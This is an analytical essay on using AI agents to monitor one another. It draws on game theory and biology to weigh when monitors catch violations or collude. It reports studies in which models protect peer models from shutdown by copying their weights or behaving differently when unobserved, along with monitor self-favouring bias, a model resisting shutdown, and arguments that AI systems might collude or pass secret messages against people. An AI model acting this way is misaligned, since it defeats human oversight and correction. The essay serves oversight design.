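| Models misjudge which goal matters most | They stop when told that an honest evaluation takes priority | This worked for one model in a different shutdown test |

The replication kept the relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with an employee who would lose their job after a low score. The results were similar, which is good evidence against a special loyalty to AI. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human data to be protective, since people usually are. However, a model playing a kind-hearted colleague in a story might also protect both the AI and the employee, so this comparison can't show whether the behavior comes from a learned norm or from role-play.

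To test for role-play, researchers need settings that models don't take for fiction. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks inside Google's real research code, with opportunities to misbehave. Without prompts that encouraged scheming, the models didn't scheme, and they rarely suspected a test. This somewhat supports the view that contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger, but the study tested scheming in general, not whether a model would protect a peer. Kahn, however, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's model even when Potter's team ran the scenario in software that companies use to build agents, though the scenario itself was still invented. The best test would be to put genuinely poor work by a familiar agent into a monitor's normal workload and check whether the monitor marks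 it fairly.

Unclear priorities might explain some of the behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown came first. The same instruction would be easy to test here, but it might not work, because Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that its prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal.

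The critics' chains of thought suggest that they usually understood the conflict. In the replication, an AI classifier judged that in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice. This model, at least, probably didn't just misunderstand its instructions. But a written justification doesn't show why the model misbehaved, since a model playing a role would probably write one too.

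It is unclear whether more capable models behave better. Peer-preservation generally declined with size across five Qwen3.5 models, though not steadily. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, the combined rate of peer-preservation behaviours stayed around 15–17% through three stages of training, but the mix of behaviours changed. Copying the peer's model fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving differently when unwatched rose from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who measured only copying would have thought that training had largely solved the problem.

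### Monitors that judge their own actions

A monitor can also favour itself. Coding agents often write a program and then review it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the agents' judgement by asking ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or right after the model had produced them.

Models rated the same work more favourably when it was part of their own conversation. In one test, ratings made in a new conversation separated correct code from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it, the AUROC fell to 0.89, because the bias raised the ratings of incorrect code more than those of correct code. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that contained a planted security flaw. Giving models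 more time to reason didn't consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias came from the code's position in the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually just produced the code. Testing a monitor on stored examples from other models can therefore make it look better than it is. In the code test, a monitor judging another model's work kept its AUROC of 0.99 even in the format that biased its judgments of its own work.

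A monitor with this bias may approve its own harmful action without any agreement or plan. Khullar and colleagues conclude that silence that looks like collusion isn't decisive evidence of scheming, and that a monitor can stay silent even when it isn't scheming.

### Assigning a monitor's duties

The team experiments support making one agent responsible for the finished system. The insurer's monitor, for example, could run sample claims through the whole pipeline and compare each payment with the customer's original photographs. A written specification could forbid the assessor from treating a guessed date as established. Reviewing each agent separately would miss that kind of fault.

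The lead also needs enough authority to act. In the experiments it could edit any file, which is a lot of power for an agent that might be wrong. An insurer might prefer a monitor that can only hold a payment and call the claims manager, which would keep a person in charge. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with so little power, so the insurer would have to check that it works. Adding a lead didn't improve Opus 4.1's results on the sepsis task, which is a good reason to test any arrangement with the model that will be used.

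Peer-preservation is a reason to separate evaluating an AI system from deciding whether to shut it down. The critics knew that a low score would shut the peer down. An operator could instead ask the monitor for specific facts, such as which claims contain errors, and leave the decision to a person. The monitor shouldn't be able to change the shutdown settings or move the other agent's files, whatever its motives.

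*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) proposes hiding model names from an AI supervisor while keeping them in a log that people can inspect. This is easy to do, but Dietrich hasn't tested it, and the experiments give more reason to hide the agents' shared history than the model names. Hiding that history would probably reduce the bias without eliminating it, since critics also protected peers they had reason to distrust.

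Dietrich also suggests giving a monitor the same cases with and without signs that someone is watching, and treating a consistent difference as a failure. An operator can add cases with known faults and count how many the monitor reports. If it reports 18 of 20 faults in unfamiliar agents' work but only 9 of 20 in the work of an agent it knows, the problem is more likely to be favouritism than poor detection. Monitors should also be able to decline a case openly, so that an objection reaches a person and another monitor can take over.

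For agents that review their own work, Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the record and the proposed action into a new conversation. This takes more compute because the model has to process the material again, but it avoids most of the bias they found. The operator should then test the monitor on actions that the same model has just produced, which it is most likely to judge too leniently.

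## The incentives behind mutual policing

Assigning an agent to monitor others doesn't in itself give it an incentive to do so. Checking another agent's work takes time and computing power that the monitor could use for something else, and most of the benefit goes to others. An operator can instruct its own monitors to do this work, but agents that police one another without such instructions, or that belong to different companies, need some other motive. If agents respond to rewards and penalties, researchers can use game theory to work out what that motive has to be.

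### The inspection game

Suppose the insurer's assessor can save effort by approving claims without opening the photographs, and the monitor can check whether it opened them. If the assessor breaks the rule, it gains *g* when the monitor doesn't check and loses *F* when the monitor does. Checking lowers the monitor's payoff by *c*, and catching a violation raises it by *r*. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do.

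| | Assessor breaks the rule | Assessor follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks | Monitor gets *r* − *c*, assessor gets −*F* | Monitor gets −*c*, assessor gets 0 |
| Monitor doesn't check | Monitor gets 0, assessor gets *g* | Both get 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable if *r* is greater than *c*. If the monitor always checks, the assessor follows the rule, so checking is wasted effort and the monitor has reason to stop. Once it stops, the assessor breaks the rule, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

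Let *p* be the chance of a check. Breaking the rule gives the assessor (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, which equals 0 when

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*)

Let *v* be the chance of a violation. Checking gives the monitor *vr* − *c* on average, which equals 0 when

*v* = *c*/*r*

With *g* = 1, *F* = 4, *c* = 1 and *r* = 10, the monitor checks 20% of cases and the assessor breaks the rule in 10%. The table shows what happens when one of these values changes.

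| Change | Cases the monitor checks | Cases with a violation | Cases with a violation that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Penalty *F* rises from 4 to 9 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Reward *r* rises from 10 to 20 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Cost *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 4% |

A heavier penalty lets the monitor check half as often but doesn't reduce violations, and slightly more of them go undetected. To reduce violations, an operator has to cut the resources each check takes or increase the monitor's reward for catching a violation.

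This result assumes that both sides know the payoffs, a check always reveals a violation, the penalty always follows, and the monitor cares only about *c* and *r*. It also assumes that the two meet only once, so neither can use the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games. If a check reveals only half of violations, both rates double, to 40% and 20%. If it reveals fewer than 20%, even constant checking won't deter the assessor.

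The result also changes if the inspector can announce a rate of checking and bind itself to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. Suppose the operator does the checking and loses 10 whenever a violation escapes. Without a commitment, violations happen in 5% of cases, because *c*/(*r* + 10) is 1/20, and the operator loses 0.5 per case on average. If the operator commits to checking 21% of cases, breaking the rule gives the assessor 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05, so the assessor always follows the rule and the operator's loss falls to 0.21 per case.

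It is hard for a person to keep a commitment to check when the checks never find anything. It is easier for software, which can pick cases at random and require the monitor to check them. But a monitor that cares only about its reward for catches would never choose this arrangement, because it would spend resources on checks and catch nobody.

### Who punishes those who don't punish

When several agents could do the policing, each would rather leave it to the others. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens,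 but if one kept everything while the others gave everything, that student ended with 44 and the other three with 24.

In some rounds, students could pay to punish others after seeing how much those others had given. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Two points cost the punisher 2 tokens, and ten points cost 30.

In one version of the experiment, the groups changed every round, so punishers could not expect to benefit from anyone's better behaviour later. Students who could punish still contributed 58% of their tokens, two to four times as much as those who couldn't. Without punishment, contributions fell almost to zero. Selfish players would never have punished, and because everyone would have known this, nobody would have contributed either. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people dislike being the "sucker" who cooperates while others free-ride,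 and will pay to punish those who do.

Agents without that dislike face a second free-rider problem. Suppose the three contributors each give the free-rider two points. It loses 60% of its 44 tokens and keeps 17.6, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If one contributor doesn't punish, the free-rider keeps 26.4, which is still low enough to deter it. That contributor saves 2 tokens, but if all three reason this way, nobody punishes the free-rider.

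A group can punish members that don't punish others. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let members of five-person groups punish free-riders individually or pay €0.50 in advance for a "police". The police fined each free-rider €1 for every member who had paid. Later in the game, the researchers extended both kinds of punishment to people who contributed to the common project but didn't punish. In the last ten rounds, 87.5% of the time, most members of a group paid for the police, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

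When all five members paid for the police, one who stopped would save €0.50 but face a €4 fine, so the arrangement was very stable. It was also expensive. Full cooperation without punishment would have earned each person €1.05 a round, and paying for the police reduced that to €0.55. The same rule could hold a group to a harmful practice just as firmly, because a member that refused to enforce it would pay the same fine.

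Groups can also give one member the job of policing the rest. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) let followers fund a leader who could punish any of them. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in multi-agent systems using a game in which a leader can see what every agent contributes and fine the others, but nobody can fine the leader.

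### Guarding the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The lecture starts from the Roman author Juvenal, who doubted that anyone could trust guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain of guards never ends.

Hurwicz gives several ways to end the regress in which every guardian needs another guardian. People he calls "intervenors" have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to restrain others. Voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Self-interest can also be enough. In one example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials ran a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

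Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards. One guard protects the treasure, a second checks on the first, and a third checks on the second. The first guard also checks on the third, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth. Hurwicz notes that this works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest.

That condition is hard for AI monitors to meet. Three copies of one model may all overlook the same theft, however the operator arranges them. A guard that notices the theft may do better by staying silent. In the inspection game, a caught violator would pay the monitor up to *g* + *F* for silence, because it would keep its gain *g* and avoid the penalty *F*. If *F* is 4, the violator would pay at most 5, which is less than the 10 the monitor earns by reporting. If *F* is 14, it would pay up to 15, so a bribe between 10 and 15 would leave both better off. Heavier penalties therefore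 require larger rewards for reporting. Guards arranged in a circle can collude without money, because each can stay silent in return for another's silence.

A circle of AI monitors can still be useful if its members make different mistakes and someone outside the circle can test them. That person has the same role as Hurwicz's voters, so the circle reduces how much people have to check but doesn't replace them.

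### When policing evolves

Honeybees police one another, though no one designed the arrangement. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy these eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that about 40% of workers lay eggs in colonies without a queen, where policing is absent, compared with only 0.01–0.1% in colonies with a queen.

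Family ties help to explain why workers police each other. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) compares a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, which is 1/2 on the paper's scale, with its relatedness to other workers' sons, which is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) if the queen mated with *n* males.

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons |
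|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so a worker that destroys another worker's egg makes room for a closer relative. Policing therefore benefits the worker's own genes as well as the colony.

Relatedness only partly explains worker policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller conclude that policing also evolves because unchecked egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later analysis of more than 100 species, which found that relatedness had an effect but left much of the variation unexplained.

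*Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) presents a more general model. Members of a group compete for shared resources, which lowers what the group produces. *R* is the members' relatedness, and *c* is the share of its own success that an individual would give up to police fully. Without policing, relatives show some restraint, and the group achieves a share *R* of its potential.

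If an individual does a small amount *a* of policing, it gives up *caR* of its success. Because its relatives tend to do the same, the group's average policing rises by *aR*, and this recovers the same fraction of the 1 − *R* that the group was losing to competition. The gain is *aR*(1 − *R*). It exceeds the cost if

*R* < 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, policing can spread in groups with a relatedness below 0.8. Closer relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would do them more harm than good. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, qualify this with explicit genetic models. They found that relatedness and competition each strengthen selection for policing, but when competition and policing affect each other, less related groups can still end up with more policing.

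AI agents don't evolve like this unless developers keep copying the ones that police well, so the model is more useful for understanding whom policing benefits. Policing spreads because it helps the group that does it, and nothing in the model makes it benefit anyone outside. Bees, for example, police for the good of the colony rather than the beekeeper. The July agents similarly enforced their own holds and promises but rarely objected to the attack. An operator that relies on policing to arise by itself may get a more cohesive population that is no easier to control.

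Honeybees also show that policing can deter selfishness almost completely. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) argues that effective policing can remove the incentive to be selfish. Honeybee workers are closer to the committed inspector than to the inspector in the ordinary inspection game, since they keep destroying other workers' eggs even though hardly any workers lay them. But policing favours individuals that can evade it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe Cape honeybees whose eggs survive in other colonies, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's.

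### Paying auditors to be vigilant

If companies know that an inspector is committed to inspecting them, they comply and it catches nobody, so someone has to pay it for something other than catches. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines this problem for private auditors of AI companies. An auditor can invest in good tools and detect unsafe development 60% of the time, or save the money and detect nothing. Investing leaves it 1 unit worse off. Companies see the auditor's choice before making their own, and the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

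Under what Bova and colleagues call Adversarial Incentives, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under Vigilant Incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later finds unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. With a payment of 1.2 and companies that behave safely only when they face a good auditor, the auditor's profits are:

| Auditor's choice | What companies do | Profit from bounties | Profit from Vigilant Incentives |
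|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in good tools | Develop AI safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Don't invest | Develop AI unsafely | 0 | 0 |

Bounties fail in this model because a good auditor deters the behaviour it would be paid to catch. Raising the bounty doesn't help, since the auditor still has no violations to catch. In the inspection game, by contrast, a larger reward did reduce violations, because the assessor couldn't see whether the monitor was checking. Bounties might work better if companies couldn't tell good auditors from bad ones.

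Vigilant Incentives only work if the government discovers failures independently, because otherwise it wouldn't know when to take the money back. If companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, auditors don't invest, because at this level of payment they would expect to lose about 0.57 by doing so. When the risks are low, good auditors can slow development that society would prefer to go ahead. In the simulations, which had 50 auditors and 50 companies, many auditors invested when the risks justified it, but some became complacent once companies were behaving safely.

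The same reasoning applies to an AI monitor trained with rewards. A monitor rewarded only for catches gets little from watching well-behaved agents, and it may learn to raise alarms about harmless actions if nobody checks the alarms. A developer could instead reward the monitor by default and withdraw the reward when it misses a fault. This would require independent evidence of missed faults, which the developer could get by planting faults in the monitor's workload.

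*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a company's commercial interest in releasing a model can distort its judgement of whether the model is safe enough, and recommends independent auditors for this reason. A company that develops both the agents and their monitor has the same conflict of interest.

### Language-model agents that can punish one another

Several experiments have tested whether sanctions make AI agents cooperate, and the results conflict. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents played a public goods game with 20 tokens each and chose every round whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Members of that group received extra tokens, which they could spend to reward or punish one another. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional language models contributed 69–94% of their tokens. Reasoning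 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, contributed only 27–63%, and their reasoning led explicitly to free-riding. The reasoning models were from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, so newer ones may behave differently.

The option to punish was evidently not enough to make those reasoning models cooperate. The traditional models' high contributions do not prove that punishment worked, since language models often cooperate without it.

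In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies, some of which required them to punish both defectors and agents that failed to punish. The agents identified the right targets very reliably, but defectors took over by the second round of strategy changes when the language model set the size of the penalties. Cooperative strategies won after the researchers raised the penalty to several times what the punisher gave up to impose it.

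This shows that agents can carry out a policing rule accurately and that weak penalties can make it fail, but not that agents would choose to police, because they were instructed to.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with people most directly. In the human experiments it reproduced, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions by roughly 12 tokens, but it produced no gain among agents of any model size. The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliation, since the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Agents that contributed more were punished more, which would discourage the contributions that punishment was meant to encourage.

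Motive probably explains the difference from Fehr and Gächter's students. People punish free-riders partly because free-riding makes them angry, and other people expect this. An agent that has learned to be helpful may contribute without the threat of punishment, while one that reasons its way to free-riding may also conclude that punishing others isn't worth it.

### What a penalty means to a trained model

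A fine in these experiments is a number in the text that an agent reads. It deters the agent only if training has made the model treat that number as something to avoid. A penalty during training changes the model's parameters, which makes some behaviour less likely later, whether or not the model anticipated the penalty. It may also teach the model to avoid detection rather than the violation. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty it uses in training will have the same effect when an operator merely announces it to a running agent.

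One way to test whether a model responds to the name of a sanction as well as its payoffs is to change the name and keep the payoffs the same. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did this with four names, including "fee" and "punishment".

The inspection game suggests another test, in which an experimenter tells an agent the true chance of a check and raises it until the agent stops breaking the rule. With *g* at 1 and *F* at 4, an agent that weighed the payoffs as stated would stop at about 20%. If it kept breaking the rule until the chance reached 50%, it would be acting as if the penalty were only 1, a quarter of its stated size. The same method would measure how much a reward for catches matters to a monitor.

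The July incident suggests that at least some agents respond to an expected penalty, since they didn't simply submit their flags because they feared an automated scorer would disqualify them. But most of them then looked for a way past the scorer, a choice that the simple inspection game leaves out. Hurwicz would call this part of the "true game", which includes every move the players can make, legal or not. The penalty also no longer deterred agents that already considered themselves "poisoned", because they expected to fail whatever they did next. An operator that imposes its heaviest penalty for a first offence may likewise fail to deter later ones.

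Blocking an action avoids some of these difficulties. Honeybees don't need to punish a worker that lays an egg, because destroying the egg removes the benefit of laying it. Hurwicz's mechanical example is a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Without a penalty, however, the monitor has to catch far more attempts. If an agent gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 0.2 on every attempt, it stops benefiting from violations only when the monitor blocks at least 80% of attempts, compared with the 20% it had to check in the first example. But every blocked attempt is harmless, even if the agent doesn't care about penalties.

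## Would rival AI systems check one another or collude?

The inspection game takes its payoffs as given. For AI systems to keep one another in check, someone has to set those payoffs, and the systems must be unable to get more by working together. People disagree about whether these conditions could still hold once AI systems become much more capable than their owners.

The case for mutual checking rests on four premises:

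- Only AI systems will be fast enough to catch other AI systems.
- Developers can give AI systems separate identities and interests.
- Reporting a rival can pay more than colluding with it.
- People will keep control of the rewards.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

The science-fiction writer David Brin argues, most directly in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, that AI systems should compete to keep one another in check. He says that only competition among powerful people has ever restrained them, for example when lawyers face other lawyers in court. He wants AI systems to earn rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, for exposing others that behave badly. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he adds that the rivals must be independent and roughly equal in ability.

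Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, also insists that each system have an individual identity, because incentives for accountability work only on individuals. A reward has to reach the system that made the report, and a penalty has to reach the offender.

Brin distrusts identity codes because a clever system could forge them. He proposes that every highly capable AI system keep a "Soul Kernel" in one specific piece of hardware. The system could do most of its work elsewhere, but a customer or rival could contact the kernel to confirm the system's identity, and refuse to do business if the check failed. A system that lost its kernel, perhaps through a court case, would have to find another trusted host or offer a revised version of itself. Less capable systems would need a registered system to vouch for them. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026),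 Brin calls for a unique digital licence for every agent.

A kernel would show which system had acted, but not whether two systems had different interests. A thousand copies of one model could each register a kernel and still pursue the same goal. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, a register provides thin identity, but rewards and penalties require thick identity. Brin writes of his proposal, "I don't know that it will work," though he thinks nothing else can.

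### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler relies less on rewards than on how people arrange the systems. He imagines question-answering systems that are far more capable than people and that nobody can trust individually. Some propose answers and others look for faults. If one honest objection is enough to expose a deceptive answer, the deception works only if every critic goes along with it.

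The table gives the conditions that Drexler thinks help or hinder collusion. It follows his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which added communication to the list.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can succeed without it | The whole plan fails |
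| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed roles |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | They meet repeatedly and see what others do | Each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge of the situation | All of them know these facts | They lack shared knowledge of them |

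The first three conditions work together. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of reporting a deceptive answer. The chance that nobody reports it depends on how many critics there are and how independently they decide:

| Critics | They decide independently | They all act alike in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 45% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% |

With twenty independent critics, at least one report is almost certain. But if the critics act alike half the time, the chance that none of them reports never falls below 40%, however many the operator adds. The operator must also be willing to act on a single report, despite the extra false alarms. With five independent critics, the chance of at least one report is 67%, but the chance of three or more is about 6%.

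Drexler argues that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion. For example, varied critics find more faults, and systems that do different jobs need different information. In what he calls an agency architecture, AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

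### Evidence from pricing experiments

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested some of these conditions with agents that set prices for competing sellers. The language-model agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. In each period, an agent chose a price and then learned how much it had sold and earned, but it didn't know the formula linking prices to sales. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level. Except where noted, the agents were told to consider long-term profit.

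| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one of them focused on short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less information about past prices | 7% |
| Two agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One agent and one simple trial-and-error learning program | 2–8% |

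These results fit Drexler's conditions fairly well. Five sellers failed to sustain high prices, and differences in goals, information or type of program also weakened collusion. But adding sellers didn't always weaken it, since three sellers kept prices higher than two did. A difference in model size hardly helped. The larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, so a smaller version of a model may not be an independent check on a larger one.

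The five sellers that failed to collude were similar agents, so a shared model doesn't always produce a shared interest. Each had its own profit to maximise, which gave it a reason to undercut the others. A monitor, however, benefits from reporting only if someone arranges a reward. The sellers also couldn't change the rules of the market or take the customers' money directly, while the main objections to mutual checking concern systems that could.

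### Speed is no help if people can't judge the reports

The July incident partly supports the premise about speed, since people couldn't have kept up with the agents' messages. But a faster monitor might have changed little, because OpenAI's staff had already seen a message board in June and let the run continue.

If AI systems are too fast for people to follow, people will also find it hard to tell whether an AI system's report is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They question whether a monitor can be capable enough to understand every trick and still be limited enough that nobody needs to worry about it betraying people.

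### Separate interests don't rule out cooperation

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave people out. If one wanted to build telescopes and another wanted to build libraries, each might prefer half of the world's resources to the small share that people allowed it. Two systems would have nothing to gain from a bargain only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, and Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods could produce such a pair.

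Cooperation also requires trust, and *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how AI systems might establish it. They might inspect each other's internal workings for honesty, or jointly build a successor that pursued both their goals. People couldn't join such an agreement because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Nobody has shown that AI systems can do this, but a weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on it. Colonial powers that were bitter enemies could still divide up a territory at its inhabitants' expense, partly because they negotiated with each other far more often than with the inhabitants. AI systems that exchange thousands of messages for every one a person reads would have a similar advantage over people.

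Brin thinks people could still be useful allies, since their resources might decide which AI rival wins. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the rivals could respect one another's property rights but not people's, just as farmers don't consider another farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The strength of Brin's argument therefore depends on what people have that the AI systems need and can't take. Mohseni's bargaining model leads to a similar conclusion.

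### When colluding pays more than reporting

The premise about payoffs depends on how much there is to gain. Suppose that *n* systems could together take a prize worth *V* and share it equally. A system that reports the plan gets a reward *w*. If it keeps quiet, it gets its share of the prize provided that all the others keep quiet too, which has probability *s*. Otherwise it loses *L*. Colluding pays more than reporting if

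*sV*/*n* − (1 − *s*)*L* > *w*

In the table, *w* is 10, *L* is 50, and each of the other systems independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet.

| Systems | Value of the prize | Chance that all the others keep quiet | Average payoff from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 66% | −4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 66% | 114 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14% | −36 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 14% | 632 |

With a prize of 1,000, increasing the number of systems from five to twenty makes reporting the better choice. With a prize of 100,000, colluding is the better choice again for twenty systems, even though the plan would probably fail. Colluding is also better with a prize of 1,000 if the twenty systems are certain to make the same choice, because each gets 50 by colluding and only 10 by reporting.

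People could respond by raising the reward for informing, but only up to what they own and can protect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. Once AI systems can seize the reward, it becomes something they can gain by colluding.

They also expect the incentive to collude to be strongest when AI systems are helping people build a superintelligence that shares human goals. If the project succeeded, systems with other goals would never get another chance to take control, so they would have the most reason to collude just before it was finished. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use mutually suspicious AI systems on that project. It matters much less when the systems check insurance claims, because they would gain little by colluding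 and the insurer can switch them off.

### Drexler's reply

The calculation assumes that the systems want the prize. Drexler replies that a question-answering system needs no lasting goals. People could run a fixed model on one question, record its answer and then run it on the next with no memory of earlier questions. Such a system couldn't return a favour or punish a betrayal later, so the threats that sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma wouldn't work.

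He also considers the worst case, in which the systems do have dangerous goals and infer that other superintelligent systems exist. He argues that they would also infer that some of those systems were unlike them and had the job of exposing deception, so they would see that colluding was risky or impossible. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he says this argument doesn't assume any limit on the systems' intelligence.

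Drexler claims that people can find some arrangement of AI systems that resists collusion. To refute this, critics would have to show that collusion is likely in every practical arrangement, not just give examples of arrangements that fail. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that the usual argument "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Drexler's logic is sound, but companies may not use a safe arrangement even if one exists.

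Many current agents don't fit his description, because they keep notes and share files. Removing an agent's memory isn't enough if the agent can write somewhere that later agents read, as the July agents could.

Experiments by Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that a lack of memory also doesn't prevent copies from making the same choice in a single round. Limits on communication may be hard to enforce too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that models can already pass one another secret messages even when developers trained them separately.

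Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate against people, but asks how people could use such systems to protect themselves from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that people could use the weaker systems to design and test defences in advance. Yudkowsky thinks a system that works on one narrow engineering problem would be safer than a group of systems that spy on one another, because spying requires thinking about deception and other minds.

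### A large ensemble may resist where two players would not

A position between the two comes from discussion of the open agency architecture, a proposal for using powerful AI as separate components rather than one agent. On this view, Drexler is right that people can make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and a large ensemble. In an unrestricted game between two players, such as a debate judged by a person, collusion becomes nearly certain as the players approach superintelligence.

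The difference is plausible because each debater needs only one partner to collude. If the other has a 90% chance of going along, collusion has a 90% chance of working. With twenty systems, a member needs nineteen others to go along, and if each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 14%. This advantage depends on the systems deciding independently, so twenty copies of one debater may be little better than two at preventing collusion.

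The same view supports giving AI systems jobs in which a bad contribution can't make the result wrong. For example, an ordinary program can search for the cheapest delivery route while AI systems suggest which routes to examine first. If the program rules out a route only after proving that it can't be the cheapest, bad suggestions make the search slower but can't change the answer. The AI systems would have little to gain by coordinating their suggestions. This works only for problems where a program can check the answer, which excludes many of the judgements that people want from AI monitors.

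### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model and asks them to watch one another. Each copy is fast enough and as capable as the agents it checks, but the copies probably share blind spots.

Copies of an AI wouldn't have separate interests just because they had separate names. Yudkowsky and Soares treat instances that work towards the same end as pieces of a single AI, however many there are. Drexler accepts that people must sometimes count several copies as one source of information. Instructions can separate the copies' interests to some extent, as the pricing experiments suggest, but only if the copies care more about the goals they are given than about any goal they share.

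A thousand copies of one model may nearly all make the same decision about whether to report an offence. If training has left a 10% chance that the model won't report a certain kind of offence, and all its copies behave alike, there is a 10% chance that none of the thousand will report it. But if the developer managed to train the model to report, nearly every copy would do so. Rewarding individual copies may have little effect, since a copy's choices may not depend on which of them gets the reward.

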